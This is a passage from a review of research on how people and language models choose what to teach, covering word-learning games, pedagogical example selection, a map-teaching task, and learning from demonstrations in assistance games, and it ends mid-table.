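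Other studies of learning have had mixed results. Shi, Gu and Vigliocco (2022), in *Prosodic modulations in child-directed language and their impact on word learning*, recorded 38 caregivers talking about toys with 3- and 4-year-olds. Children whose caregivers raised their average pitch more for unknown names were better at recognising those toys afterwards and had larger vocabularies a year later, even after the researchers allowed for their initial vocabulary. Caregivers as a group didn't reliably raise their average pitch for unknown names, but they did use a wider range of pitch and, the first time they mentioned a toy, speak more slowly and vary their loudness more. Of these adjustments, only the greater variation in loudness was linked to recognising the toys, and the link was weak.

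Lin and Arunachalam found no sign of a benefit with verbs in *From Input to Intake*. They asked 40 parents to direct their child, aged 30 to 36 months, to a video of an action such as running or snarling. Parents talked for longer when they thought the child didn't know the verb, but none of the study's measures of the parents' speech predicted how well the children did on a later test of the harder verbs. With only six such verbs and 40 children, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

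## A word game in which teaching the partner pays

A parent who teaches a word only to save effort later should care how much easier naming is than pointing, and how often the word will come up again. Recordings of family life don't reveal either, so Morris and Yurovsky set both in an online game. They first outlined the experiment in *Communicative pressure can lead to input that supports language learning* (2018), where they described the adult players as taking the role of parents whose children know less of the language.

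### Nine invented words

The players were 480 adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each player first saw nine unfamiliar objects, each with an invented name. Three of the names appeared four times in this training, three appeared twice and three appeared once. In a recall test before the game, players remembered an average of 6.28 of the nine names.

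The player then had to get a partner to pick out each object three times. On every turn the player saw the target and all nine objects, and could click on the target, type its name or do both. Clicking was a way of pointing and left no doubt about which object the player meant. A name was useful only if the partner knew it. Doing both showed the partner which object the name belonged to, and Morris and Yurovsky told players in advance that they could teach the partner a word this way. After each message, the player saw which object the partner had chosen.

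The partner was a computer program. Morris and Yurovsky told players that it had received no training in the words, the same training as they had, or twice as much. The program's starting vocabulary matched this, with none, five or all nine of the words. When it received a name, it searched its vocabulary for a word that differed by no more than two letters, to allow for spelling mistakes. If it found none, it guessed among the objects whose names weren't in its vocabulary.

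The player earned 100 points if the partner chose correctly, minus a deduction for the message. The deduction applied even if the partner chose wrongly. There were two lists of deductions, and each player saw only one.

| | Cheap speech | Dearer speech |
|---|---|---|
| Price of pointing | 70 | 50 |
| Price of naming | 0 | 20 |
| Points from a successful point | 30 | 50 |
| Points from a successful name | 100 | 80 |
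| Points from doing both | 30 | 30 |

There were six groups of 80 players, one for each combination of the three kinds of partner and two price lists. Morris and Yurovsky excluded 51 players who failed a check on what they had been told about the partner, and another 28 who typed English-like labels such as "pricklyyone". These labels described the objects, much as parents did with "spotted leopard", but the partner in this game knew no English. The results were similar when all these players were included.

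### When players taught

Players taught most when they believed the partner had no training. The odds of teaching on a given turn (the chance of teaching divided by the chance of not teaching) were about 80% lower if the partner had the same training as the player, and 97% lower if the partner had twice as much. These figures come from logistic regression coefficients of −1.63 and −3.51.

The odds of teaching were about 62% lower when speaking used more points, since a name then saves fewer points in later rounds. Teaching also became rarer as the game went on. Compared with an object's first appearance, the odds of teaching its name were 57% lower on the second and 81% lower on the third.

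Players were a little more likely to teach names they had seen two or four times in training than names they had seen once. This is unsurprising, since they couldn't teach a name they had forgotten.

When players weren't teaching, they also chose sensibly between naming and pointing. They named objects more often when their partner was better trained, when the penalty for speaking was small, and when the object had appeared before. But even with an untrained partner and a small penalty for speaking, they taught on fewer than half of the objects' first appearances. A player who remembered 6.28 of the nine names could have taught on about 70% of those appearances. Many players evidently passed up chances to teach, even though teaching would have been worthwhile, as the calculations below show.

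### From a belief to a message

Morris and Yurovsky's model is a POMDP in which the partner's vocabulary, *v*, is hidden. The planner bases its belief, *b*, about that vocabulary on its own learning. It estimates the chance, *p*, of learning a word from one clear exposure by finding the value that best explains which names it remembers. It then assumes that the partner learns at the same rate, and that a partner with no training knows none of the names. If *p* is 0.5, a partner who has seen a word once has a 50% chance of knowing it, and one who has seen it twice has a 75% chance.

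The planner then works out the expected utility of each action *a*, which can be pointing, naming or both:

EU[a | b] = E over v from b of ( U(a | v) + γ · E over v′, o′, a′ of EU[a′ | b′] )

Here E is a probability-weighted average, and U(a | v) is the number of points the action earns now if the partner's vocabulary is *v*. The remaining term is the value of what comes afterwards, where v′, o′, a′ and b′ are the next vocabulary, observation, action and belief. The discount, γ, determines how much the future counts. Morris and Yurovsky set it at 0.5, following earlier work, so points in the next round count half as much as points now, and points in the round after that a quarter as much.

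The choice itself is noisy, and follows the same rule as the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model:

P(a | b) ∝ exp(α · EU[a | b])

Morris and Yurovsky chose α = 2 by hand and report that other values give similar results. (Their printed formula has α in front of the exponential, where it would have no effect. Their description of α fits only the form above.)

After acting, the planner observes which object the partner picks, *o*, and revises its belief:

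b′(v′) ∝ P(o | v′, a) · Σ P(v′ | v, a) · b(v)

The sum runs over every vocabulary the partner might have had before the message, and accounts for the chance that the message changed it. Pointing and naming together add an unknown word with probability *p*. In the model, nothing else adds a word, and the partner never forgets one. The factor P(o | v′, a) gives more weight to vocabularies that would explain the partner's choice.

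In the model, a partner always picks the right object after a point, and after a name only if it knows the name. So if the partner picks wrongly even once after a name alone, the planner rules out that it knows the word. A correct choice after pointing and naming together is no evidence of whether the partner knows the word, because pointing alone would have been enough. Parents in the leopard game seem to have reasoned similarly when they gave a child little credit for a correct tap that followed a helpful description.

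### What teaching is worth

The planner's reasons for teaching are easiest to see with one object. Suppose the player knows the object's name, the partner doesn't, and teaching always succeeds. Using the name earns 100 points, while teaching or pointing earns 30. With three rounds left, the player can teach now and use the name in the next two rounds. Because points lose half their value with each round of delay, this is worth 30 + 50 + 25 = 105, compared with 30 + 15 + 7.5 = 52.5 for pointing every time.

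When the penalty for speaking is higher, teaching and then naming is worth 30 + 40 + 20 = 90, and pointing throughout is worth 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 87.5. The next table extends the calculation to the later rounds. The percentages in it come from applying the choice rule to only these two plans, with α = 2 and, for illustration, utility measured in hundreds of points.

| Rounds left | Cheap speech: teach, then name | Cheap speech: point throughout | Chance of teaching | Dearer speech: teach, then name | Dearer speech: point throughout | Chance of teaching |
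|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 105 | 52.5 | 74% | 90 | 87.5 | 51% |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | 67% | 70 | 75 | 48% |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30 | 50 | 40% |

Teaching becomes less attractive as the rounds run out, because the player has fewer chances left to use the name. When the penalty for speaking is higher, pointing becomes a better plan than teaching once two rounds are left. The model predicts both the decline in teaching over the game and the lower rate of teaching under the higher penalty.

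It also explains why players seldom taught well-trained partners. A player can try the name instead of teaching it. Suppose speech is cheap, three rounds are left, and the partner knows the word with probability *q*. If the partner knows it, the player can use the name in all three rounds, which is worth 175. If not, the player earns nothing this round and teaches in the next, which is worth 40. Trying the name is therefore worth 175*q* + 40(1 − *q*), which is more than 105 when *q* is above 0.48. A partner with the same training knew five of the nine words, or 56%, so trying the name was usually the better choice. With an untrained partner, *q* is zero and trying the name is worth only 40.

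When the penalty for speaking is higher, the advantage of teaching is much more sensitive to the assumptions. With three rounds left, it is only 2.5 points, and it disappears if the discount factor is below about 0.46. A player who wanted the highest final score wouldn't discount future points at all, and would do better to teach even with two rounds left, scoring 110 points rather than 100.

The chance that teaching succeeds matters even more. If the partner learns the word with probability *p*, the player can teach, try the name in the next round and go back to pointing if it fails. At the higher speech cost, with three rounds left, this strategy is worth 32.5 + 57.5*p*, which beats pointing only if *p* is above about 0.96. But how well an average player remembers the training implies that *p* is a little under a half. Even without discounting, *p* would have to be above about 0.69 for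 teaching to beat pointing. At the lower speech cost, teaching is never worse than pointing, because the two cost the same.

Players may have expected the partner to learn words better than they did themselves, since Morris and Yurovsky had told them that pointing and naming together would teach it a word. If they did not, most of them had no selfish reason to teach when speaking carried a higher penalty. The model can still produce some teaching in that condition because its choices are noisy, but a wish to teach would also produce it.

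### Whether players needed an aim to teach

Morris and Yurovsky are right that teaching can arise without an aim to teach. Their planner optimizes only its own points, but it teaches when the scoring is suitable and enough rounds remain.

It is harder to show that the players reasoned this way. The model's predictions correlated with the players' behaviour at 0.94, but this figure is based on 54 group averages, one for each combination of message, appearance, partner and price list. A group in which half the players always teach and half never do has the same average as a group in which every player teaches half the time, so a close match doesn't show that any individual planned ahead.

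Morris and Yurovsky also do not report how well a simpler model would have fitted. A planner that optimised only the current turn would still use names with well-trained partners and point with untrained ones, and that pattern accounts for much of the variation. A rule such as "teach a word the first time if the partner has had no training" might also fit well. To show that players looked ahead, it would help to know how much worse the fit becomes when γ is zero.

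Another, simpler explanation for the decline in teaching is that players have no reason to teach the same word twice. Even a player who cared only about teaching the partner would do most of it when a word first appeared. The reported analysis covers all turns, including those with words the player had already taught, so it can't distinguish losing interest in teaching from having nothing left to teach.

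Comparing the two scoring schemes doesn't settle the matter either. When speaking loses more points, a name saves less effort later, so a selfish player has less reason to teach. But teaching also loses 20 more points than pointing under that scheme, and no more than pointing under the other. A generous player with limited patience might teach less for that reason alone.

The partner was a program, and Morris and Yurovsky don't report whether players took it for a person. If players knew it was a program, they had little reason to want it to learn for its own sake, so their teaching is good evidence that self-interest can be enough to make people teach. In that case, the game is also poorly suited to studying teaching that comes from concern for the learner, such as a parent's concern for a child.

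The game also removed much of the difficulty of teaching. Players knew the prices, the partner's training and how often each object would appear, and they had a teaching move ready to use. A parent has to think of pointing at something while naming it, and can only guess how often leopards will come up again. The experiment therefore shows that many people will use a ready-made way of teaching when it benefits them, but not that they would come up with one.

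Other work suggests that some people find this sort of planning hard. In the signalling games of *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games*, a speaker could use an ambiguous word to learn about a listener's preferences from what the listener chose. People made more of these strategic choices over repeated trials, but some still found it hard to create opportunities to learn. Although these speakers were trying to learn rather than teach, they also had to plan ahead when choosing their words.

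Morris and Yurovsky's explanation can be tested. If parents adapt their speech only to be understood, they should adapt only the parts that affect understanding. Morris and Yurovsky note that many aspects of speech to children, such as syntax, are much the same as in speech to adults, and they suggest that a fuller model could predict which parts should change. Any adjustment that helped a child learn but did not help the conversation would need a different explanation.

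### When the partner is about to leave

The last round distinguishes a selfish communicator from a pedagogic speaker. When speech carries the higher point penalty, teaching in that round earns 30 points and pointing earns 50, so the selfish player points. A player who values the partner's future knowledge at more than 20 points still teaches. When speech carries the lower penalty, both actions earn 30 points, so even a slight wish to teach should lead a player to do so.

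Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *The cognitive science of caregiving*, outline an account of the second kind of speaker. Kleiman-Weiner divides a relationship into a period when the caregiver and learner are together and a later period when the learner is alone. A good caregiver, on this account, tries to make the learner do as well as possible in the later period. The last day together is then the last chance to teach, whereas for Morris and Yurovsky's planner it is the day when teaching has lost its point. (In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), the designers of a tutoring model adopt a similar aim by rewarding it for what the learner can do alone.)

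In the word game, the partner stopped needing a word when the player did. To separate their needs, an experimenter could let some players meet the partner for only one round and tell half of them that the partner will later use the words with somebody else. Self-interested players in either half would have no reason to pay extra to teach, but pedagogic players should teach more when the partner will need the words again.

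Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, came close to this design with a mushroom-picking game. They analysed the choices of 99 people who acted as guides and gave one piece of advice to each of 28 tourists. The guide could see the three mushrooms in the patch the tourist was about to visit. Some tourists would stop there, and others would go on to one or three more patches that the guide couldn't see.

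The guide could give an instruction to pick a particular mushroom, or describe how much a feature such as spots added to or took away from a mushroom's value. An instruction is ideal for the patch in view but no help in a later patch that lacks that mushroom. A description may be less decisive at first, but the tourist can keep using it. Sumers and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of *H*, the number of patches the tourist will visit:

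U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

With one patch, only the present choice counts. With four, the unseen patches have three-quarters of the weight.

Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with more. The change was very clear between one patch and two, and weaker between two and four (p = 0.04). Of the 99 guides, 96 used both kinds of advice.

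The guides gave more general knowledge to tourists who would need it for longer, even though they had no later rounds with those tourists in which to benefit from the teaching and never saw what the tourists picked. People can therefore adjust their teaching to how long a listener will need it without benefiting themselves, so a decline in teaching as the rounds run out isn't by itself a sign of selfishness.

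However, Sumers and colleagues had asked the guides to choose the most helpful message, so the wish to help came partly from the instructions. The guides also lost no points by choosing a description. The experiment shows that, when asked, people know how to teach in a way that will help someone later, but not that they would give anything up to do so.

Another result suggests that the guides cared about what the tourists believed as well as what they picked. Exaggerating a feature's value, such as calling spots +2 when they were worth +1, could lead a tourist to choose better mushrooms. But guides regularly gave the true value even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. They may have wanted the tourist to understand mushrooms correctly, or they may have disliked saying something false.

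Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, studied the choice between teaching and immediate efficiency more directly. Their participants preferred to improve a learner's knowledge, even if this was less efficient in the moment, but only when the knowledge would be useful later. This fits a model in which a caregiver plans for the learner's independence, and is evidence against a simple habit of teaching whenever possible. Like Morris and Yurovsky's planner, the caregiver in the model needs to estimate what the learner knows, but uses the estimate for the learner's benefit.

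Real parents don't always plan so well. In the symposium that Gopnik and colleagues describe, Shachnai and Leonard report how more than 400 American parents of preschoolers decide whether to take over a difficult task. Parents often misjudged what the child could do or how much the child would gain from trying, and stepped in when they didn't need to. A parent who ties a child's shoes gets out of the house sooner but has to tie them again the next day, like a player who keeps pointing at an object and never teaches its name.

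## Choosing the one fact a learner most needs

When an experimenter asks people to teach, they clearly intend to, but it is less clear whether they choose what to teach by working out what the learner knows. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, some psychologists define teaching as dependent on mentalizing (also called theory of mind), the ability to represent what other people think, feel and perceive. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching*, reply that this definition confuses the purpose of teaching, which is to help others learn, with how teachers do it, which may involve little more than rules of thumb.

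The experiments relevant to this dispute let the teacher show very little, such as two points on a board or one link in a map, so the teacher has to choose what to show the learner.

### Examples that point to the right answer

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, start from the fact that some true examples are more helpful than others. In their account, *h* is the concept that the teacher has in mind and *d* is the set of examples she shows. She prefers examples that would make the learner believe in *h*:

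P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The learner knows that the examples come from a helpful teacher, and asks which concept would have led her to pick them:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

P(h) is the probability the learner gave the concept beforehand. The parameter α has the same role as in the RSA model, and Shafto and colleagues kept it at 1.

Each equation depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks examples at random, then work out the learner and the teacher in turn until neither changes. The method alternates between teacher and learner as RSA does between speaker and listener, but it uses examples instead of words and runs for many more rounds.

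Suppose a strip has two squares, and the concept is either the left square alone or both squares. The learner considers these equally likely, and the teacher can mark one square that belongs to the concept. If she means "both" and picks at random, she marks the left square half the time, so a learner who sees it marked gives "left alone" a probability of two-thirds. A teacher who anticipates this learner marks the left square only a quarter of the time when she means "both". A learner who anticipates this teacher raises the probability of "left alone" to 80%, and a teacher who anticipates that marks the left square only a sixth of the time when she means "both". If they keep anticipating each other, the left square comes to mean "left alone" and the right square "both", without the two ever agreeing on a code.

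In the first of three experiments, 73 students at the University of Louisville played a version of this with rectangles. Eighteen began as teachers. The teacher saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on points to help a learner guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The equations predict that a teacher with two points to place inside the rectangle will put them in opposite corners, and that teachers will place outside points close to its edge.

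The teachers did this consistently. After allowing for the size of each region, Shafto and colleagues found that 87% of the inside points were in the corners. Of the outside points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle.

All 73 students also played as learners. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points, they tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. When one point was inside and the other outside, students who had already been teachers still tended to put the inside point in a corner, while those who had only been learners did the opposite. Some of the learners' skill at interpreting examples may therefore have come from having just chosen examples as teachers.

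This is good evidence that people choose informative examples, but it doesn't show that they adapt to a particular learner. No learner was present, and the teachers had no information about an individual learner. The equations include the learner's prior beliefs, P(h), but assume the teacher already knows them. A teacher who followed the rule "click on the corners" would have produced the same data. Shafto and colleagues point out that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, and that a process with no explicit recursion could reach the same result.

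Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, raise a similar difficulty. They asked 151 people to design necklaces that would teach a learner a set of recurring patterns. The teachers made simpler necklaces than a program that sampled at random from all the necklaces containing those patterns. A model like Shafto and colleagues' also favours simple necklaces, because they can be interpreted in fewer ways. But someone who just likes simple examples would choose much the same necklaces without considering how a learner might misread them.

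### When the teacher doesn't know where the learner starts

Real teachers seldom know P(h). If a learner already knows where the left edge of the rectangle is, the teacher should use both points to show the right edge, but she first has to find out what the learner knows. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) models a teacher who is uncertain about the learner's background knowledge and learns about it during the lesson. The model is hierarchical because the teacher has beliefs about the learner's beliefs.

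Like Morris and Yurovsky's planner, this teacher shifts her estimate of what the learner knows towards whatever would better explain the learner's response. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the learner knows the left edge. She expects a learner who knows it to draw it correctly 90% of the time, and a learner who doesn't to draw it correctly 30% of the time. If the learner draws it correctly, her estimate rises to 75%. If not, it falls to 12.5%, and she should spend a point on the left edge.

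In two online experiments with 312 adults, Chen and colleagues found that teachers chose examples that took account of what learners already knew, and adjusted them in response to feedback. The adjustment alone would be weak evidence that teachers model the learner, since a teacher can respond to confusion without having predicted it, like a director who adds a detail whenever the matcher hesitates. Choosing different examples for learners with different backgrounds is better evidence, because the teacher has to connect what a learner knows with how that learner will interpret an example.

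The teachers in Chen and colleagues' work could keep correcting their view of the learner. Choosing well is harder with only one piece of evidence and no second chance.

### One link in a map

In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025), the psychologist Sevan Harootonian and colleagues gave people this harder problem. A learner travels down a map of circles and collects the points in each circle along the way. The learner knows only some of the links between circles and takes the best route those links allow. The teacher sees the whole map and the route the learner took, but not which links the learner knows. She may reveal one link, and the learner then plans a new route. Each map comes with a new learner.

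Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, later gave the same task to language models, and describe the strategies that they compared with the teachers' choices. The most demanding is the Bayes-optimal teacher. It considers every set of links, *K*, that the learner might know, and uses the route to judge how likely each one is:

P(K | route) ∝ P(route | K) · P(K)

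This step is called inverse planning, because it works backwards from a plan to the knowledge behind it. Before seeing the route, the teacher treats every set as equally likely. It then works out how much each link *x* would help, on average:

U(x) = Σ P(K | route) · [V(K + x) − V(K)]

The sum runs over all possible sets, and V(K) is the number of points on the best route that a learner who knows *K* can find.

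The main rule of thumb ignores the learner. It adds up the points in the two circles that a link connects, and picks the link with the highest total:

F(x) = R(start of x) + R(end of x)

The two can differ even on a small map. The start links to A (1 point) and B (1 point). A links to C (2 points), and B links to D (5 points) and E (4 points). The learner goes from the start to A and then to C, for 3 points.

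The reward rule picks B–D because 1 + 5 is the highest total on the map. The Bayes-optimal teacher first uses the learner's route to infer what the learner already knows. The learner must know start–A and A–C, but can't know start–B together with B–D or B–E, because they would then have gone that way for 5 or 6 points. This leaves five equally likely possibilities for what the learner knows.

| What else the learner knows | Points gained from learning start–B | Points gained from learning B–D |
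|---|---|---|
| B–D and B–E | 3 | 0 |
| B–D only | 3 | 0 |
| B–E only | 2 | 0 |
| Start–B only | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The Bayes-optimal teacher therefore reveals start–B. The link to D, though attractive, is useless to a learner who can't get to B, and a learner who could get to B would probably have found something worth having there. Harootonian and colleagues score a teacher by dividing the average gain from the link the teacher chose by the gain from the best link. On this map, the reward rule would score 0.6/1.6, or about 38%.

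The worked examples in the study's instructions have ten circles and 17 links, which makes 131,072 possible sets of known links before the route rules any out. Nobody checks them one by one, so if people choose like the Bayes-optimal teacher, they must use a quicker method.

### Two kinds of human teacher

Some people chose links as the Bayes-optimal teacher would, while others' choices were closer to a simple rule. This difference affected how well they taught. Harootonian and colleagues report that people's average scores formed two clusters, with apparent mentalizers in the higher one and rule followers in the lower one. The task gave neither group a selfish reason to pick one link over another.

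The same people might use either strategy, depending on the circumstances. In one of the human experiments, some teachers practised on maps where the reward rule always picked the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher, and others on maps where the rule was badly misleading. Everyone was then tested on the same five maps, where the rule worked poorly. The teachers who had practised on maps where it worked relied on it more and did worse in the test. Relying on the rule is a reasonable way to save effort if the maps stay the same.

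Before choosing a link to teach, some people had to mark three links they thought the learner didn't know. They taught better than people who didn't do this, and the improvement lasted into the test, when the marking step was removed. Other people had to mark three links connected to the highest-value circles. This group followed the reward rule more, which could lower their scores.

People who follow the rule are therefore often able to consider what the learner lacks, and need only a small nudge to do it. The study attributes their reluctance to mental effort. This is plausible, but some people may also not have realised that the learner's ignorance matters until the extra step drew their attention to it.

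These results are a problem for the view that teaching requires mentalizing. The rule followers had agreed to teach and were presumably trying to help, and on some maps they revealed the same link that a mentalizing teacher would have chosen. If they weren't teaching, then two people could have the same aim, make the same choice and get the same result, yet only one of them would be teaching. It seems simpler to accept that deliberate teachers sometimes use a model of the learner and sometimes don't.

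A teacher's choices are indirect evidence of what the teacher is thinking. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues sought more direct evidence by scanning the brains of 28 people while they picked examples to teach learners how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions. The teachers represented the learners' beliefs in brain regions that people also use to think about other minds. This supports the idea that at least some human teachers model the learner rather than follow a habit that happens to produce the same choices. There is no equivalent evidence for the map task.

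### Language models as teachers

Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 language models on the task. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B. None is a current model, so the results describe systems from 2025 and earlier.

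The models received each map as text that listed the links, the points in each circle and the learner's route. In the main experiment, each run used 20 maps and their mirror images, in random order. The models received no feedback on whether their advice had worked, and their scores hardly changed from the first map to the last.

Most models scored close to the Bayes-optimal teacher, in the same range as the better human teachers. They also tended to do worse on the same maps as people did. For seven of the models, the correlation with human scores across the 20 maps was between 0.76 and 0.89. GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant correlation.

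Harootonian and colleagues identified the models' strategies by fitting each candidate strategy to the choices from each run. They compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours strategies that match the choices closely with few adjustable parameters. The Bayes-optimal teacher fitted most models best, but for o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best-fitting strategy varied from run to run, as it does from person to person.

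The comparison exaggerates how varied people are relative to the models. Harootonian and colleagues ran each model about 30 to 40 times and treated every run as a separate teacher. For eight of the 12 models, they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so those runs differed mainly in the order of the maps. Forty such runs are closer to one person taking the test 40 times than to 40 people taking it, so it isn't surprising that they clustered together.

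### Prompts that worked for people

A second experiment gave the models the same extra steps that had changed how people taught, and the models followed the instructions well. When asked for links that the learner probably didn't know, they tended to pick ones that were also likely to be unknown according to the Bayes-optimal teacher. When asked for links to high-value circles, they picked those.

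But thinking about what the learner lacked didn't reliably improve the models' teaching. Several models did worse on the test maps after practising with an extra step, especially when that step was about high-value circles. Some did worse even during practice, when they chose which link to teach right after the extra step. The reward rule became a more competitive explanation of some models' choices, but the Bayes-optimal teacher still fitted better overall.

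The models may have failed to improve partly because most were already near the top of the scale. A model that already scores like the Bayes-optimal teacher has very little to gain from considering the learner, unlike a person who follows the reward rule. But this can't explain why some models got worse. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that the models treated the extra step as a separate task and didn't use the result when they chose what to teach.

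The step also identifies only which links the learner is missing, not how useful each one would be. If a learner on the small map had gone from the start to B and then to E, the teacher could be certain that B–D was missing, but revealing it would add only one point. A teacher has to combine the two estimates, and prompting for links the learner doesn't know doesn't help with that.

### What a good fit can't settle

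A strategy can fit a teacher's choices well even if the teacher didn't use it. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might have learned a direct mapping from routes and rewards to good advice, which "mimics Bayes-optimal behavior without explicitly representing learner knowledge".

The small map shows how easily this can happen. One of the strategies in the comparison treats the task as a puzzle and values a link by the most points a traveller could still collect by taking it. By this measure, start–B is worth 6 and B–D is worth 5. The strategy therefore picks start–B for the first learner, as the Bayes-optimal teacher does, even though it ignores what the learner knows. The two choose different links for a second learner, who went from the start to B and then to E.

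| Learner's route | Bayes-optimal teacher | Reward rule | Most points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start–A–C | Start–B | B–D | Start–B |
| Start–B–E | B–D | B–D | Start–B |

Only the Bayes-optimal teacher gives the best advice to both learners. A language model that did the same would fit that teacher better than either alternative. But a teacher could do just as well here by finding the best route on the whole map and revealing the first link on it that the learner didn't take. That link is start–B for the first learner and B–D for the second. This rule uses the learner's route but doesn't estimate what the learner knows.

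Among the candidates in the comparison, which also include rules of thumb and puzzle-solving strategies, only Bayesian teachers use the learner's route. A language model that used the route sensibly in some other way would probably still look Bayesian, because the comparison includes no better description of its behaviour.

A map without E, and with a circle F worth 4 points below A, could distinguish the shortcut from Bayes-optimal teaching. The learner again goes from the start to A and C. The learner can't know A–F, because using it would have raised the total from 3 points to 5, so revealing it is sure to add 2. The best route on the map is start–B–D, with 6 points, but the learner may know neither of its links. Revealing start–B helps only if the learner already knows B–D, which has a probability of one in three, so it adds 1 point on average. The Bayes-optimal teacher therefore reveals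 A–F, whereas the shortcut still picks start–B.

Harootonian and colleagues call for tests of this kind, with families of maps on which shortcuts fail. They also suggest testing teachers with learners who don't plan in the usual way. Suppose the teacher finds out that a learner always turns toward A at the first fork, whatever else is on the map. Telling that learner about the Start–B link is then useless, however many points lie beyond it. A teacher with a learner model should change its advice at once, while one that has only learned which links usually help would have no reason to.

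The amount of computation a model can do may also matter. People seem to avoid mentalizing because it takes effort, but a language model may not be constrained in the same way. If it is, Harootonian and colleagues predict that limiting the number of words it can generate before answering should push it toward simpler rules.

Other researchers have built artificial teachers with an explicit model of the learner. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) introduces ATOM, a program that infers a student's past beliefs and chooses examples to make the student's later beliefs correct. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a teacher that watches a learner move around, infers the learner's goal and how much it can see, and then picks the most useful demonstration.

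## Whether a robot should assume its user is teaching it

A learner who watches a demonstration has to decide how much to infer from it, as the students did with the points in the rectangle experiment. A robot likewise has to decide whether to treat its user's actions as ordinary work or as chosen to teach it something.

Computer scientists study this problem with assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A user and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the user knows what earns it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write what the two are trying to maximise as an expected sum over time steps *t*:

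E of Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, *h* is the user's action, *r* is the robot's action and γ is a discount on later rewards, as in Morris and Yurovsky's model. Only the user knows the goal, θ. The robot gives each possible goal a probability and revises it after each of the user's actions. Finding the exact best strategy requires solving a POMDP, which usually takes too long for a robot to do while it works.

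Since the reward is shared, the user gains whenever the robot understands the goal, and so has a reason to act informatively even without wanting to teach. Most programs that infer goals from behaviour don't account for this. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the rewards behind them and assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching.

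### Doing a task and showing it

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when somebody will learn from what they do. In the first of two online experiments, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, knowing which one held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their path.

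People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also led toward a different goal, so going up first revealed the destination sooner. People showing the task went up first on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible sets of rules. The demonstrators knew the rules. In the showing condition, they also knew that another person would watch them and then apply the rules to a different grid.

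People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it wandered across several safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when plain white ones, which were always safe, were available. Demonstrators also recrossed tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Walking in circles over purple tiles is useful only for showing an observer that purple is safe. These detours didn't reduce the demonstrators' winnings, which were about the same as the other group's.

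Ho and colleagues explain this with the same equation that Shafto and colleagues use for teaching by example, but with paths instead of examples. The demonstrator favours paths that would lead an observer to the right rules, and assumes the observer thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task. As in the rectangle experiment, no learner was present, and the demonstrators knew nothing about any particular learner. Following a rule such as "visit every safe colour" would have produced much the same paths. The learner's points also counted toward the demonstrator's bonus, so the experiment can't show whether people would have made the effort just to help the learner.

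Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which does not account for teaching. It recovered the rules better from showing than from doing. A robot can therefore benefit from a user who teaches, even if it assumes the user is only doing the task. Whether it would benefit more by expecting to be taught is a separate question.

### Grass and pavement

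*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the question with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is forbidden, any user keeps to the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal user doesn't care and takes each route half the time, whereas a pedagogic user always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

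Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees the user keep to the pavement. A literal robot assumes a literal user, who would always do this if grass were forbidden and would do it half the time if grass were allowed. Its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + ½), or 2/3. A pragmatic robot (which Milli and Dragan call "pedagogic") assumes that the user would have crossed the grass if that were allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

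Either robot can be wrong about its user. A literal robot with a pedagogic user is too cautious, and stays at 2/3 when it could be certain. A pragmatic robot becomes too confident with a literal user, who takes the pavement half the time even when grass is allowed. Each time the user does so, the robot becomes certain that grass is not allowed.

The two robots do equally well if only their best guesses count, because both guess "forbidden" after seeing the pavement. Their performance differs when confidence also counts. In the next table, each robot's penalty is the square of the gap between its belief and the truth, averaged over both possibilities about the grass.

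| User | Robot | Average penalty |
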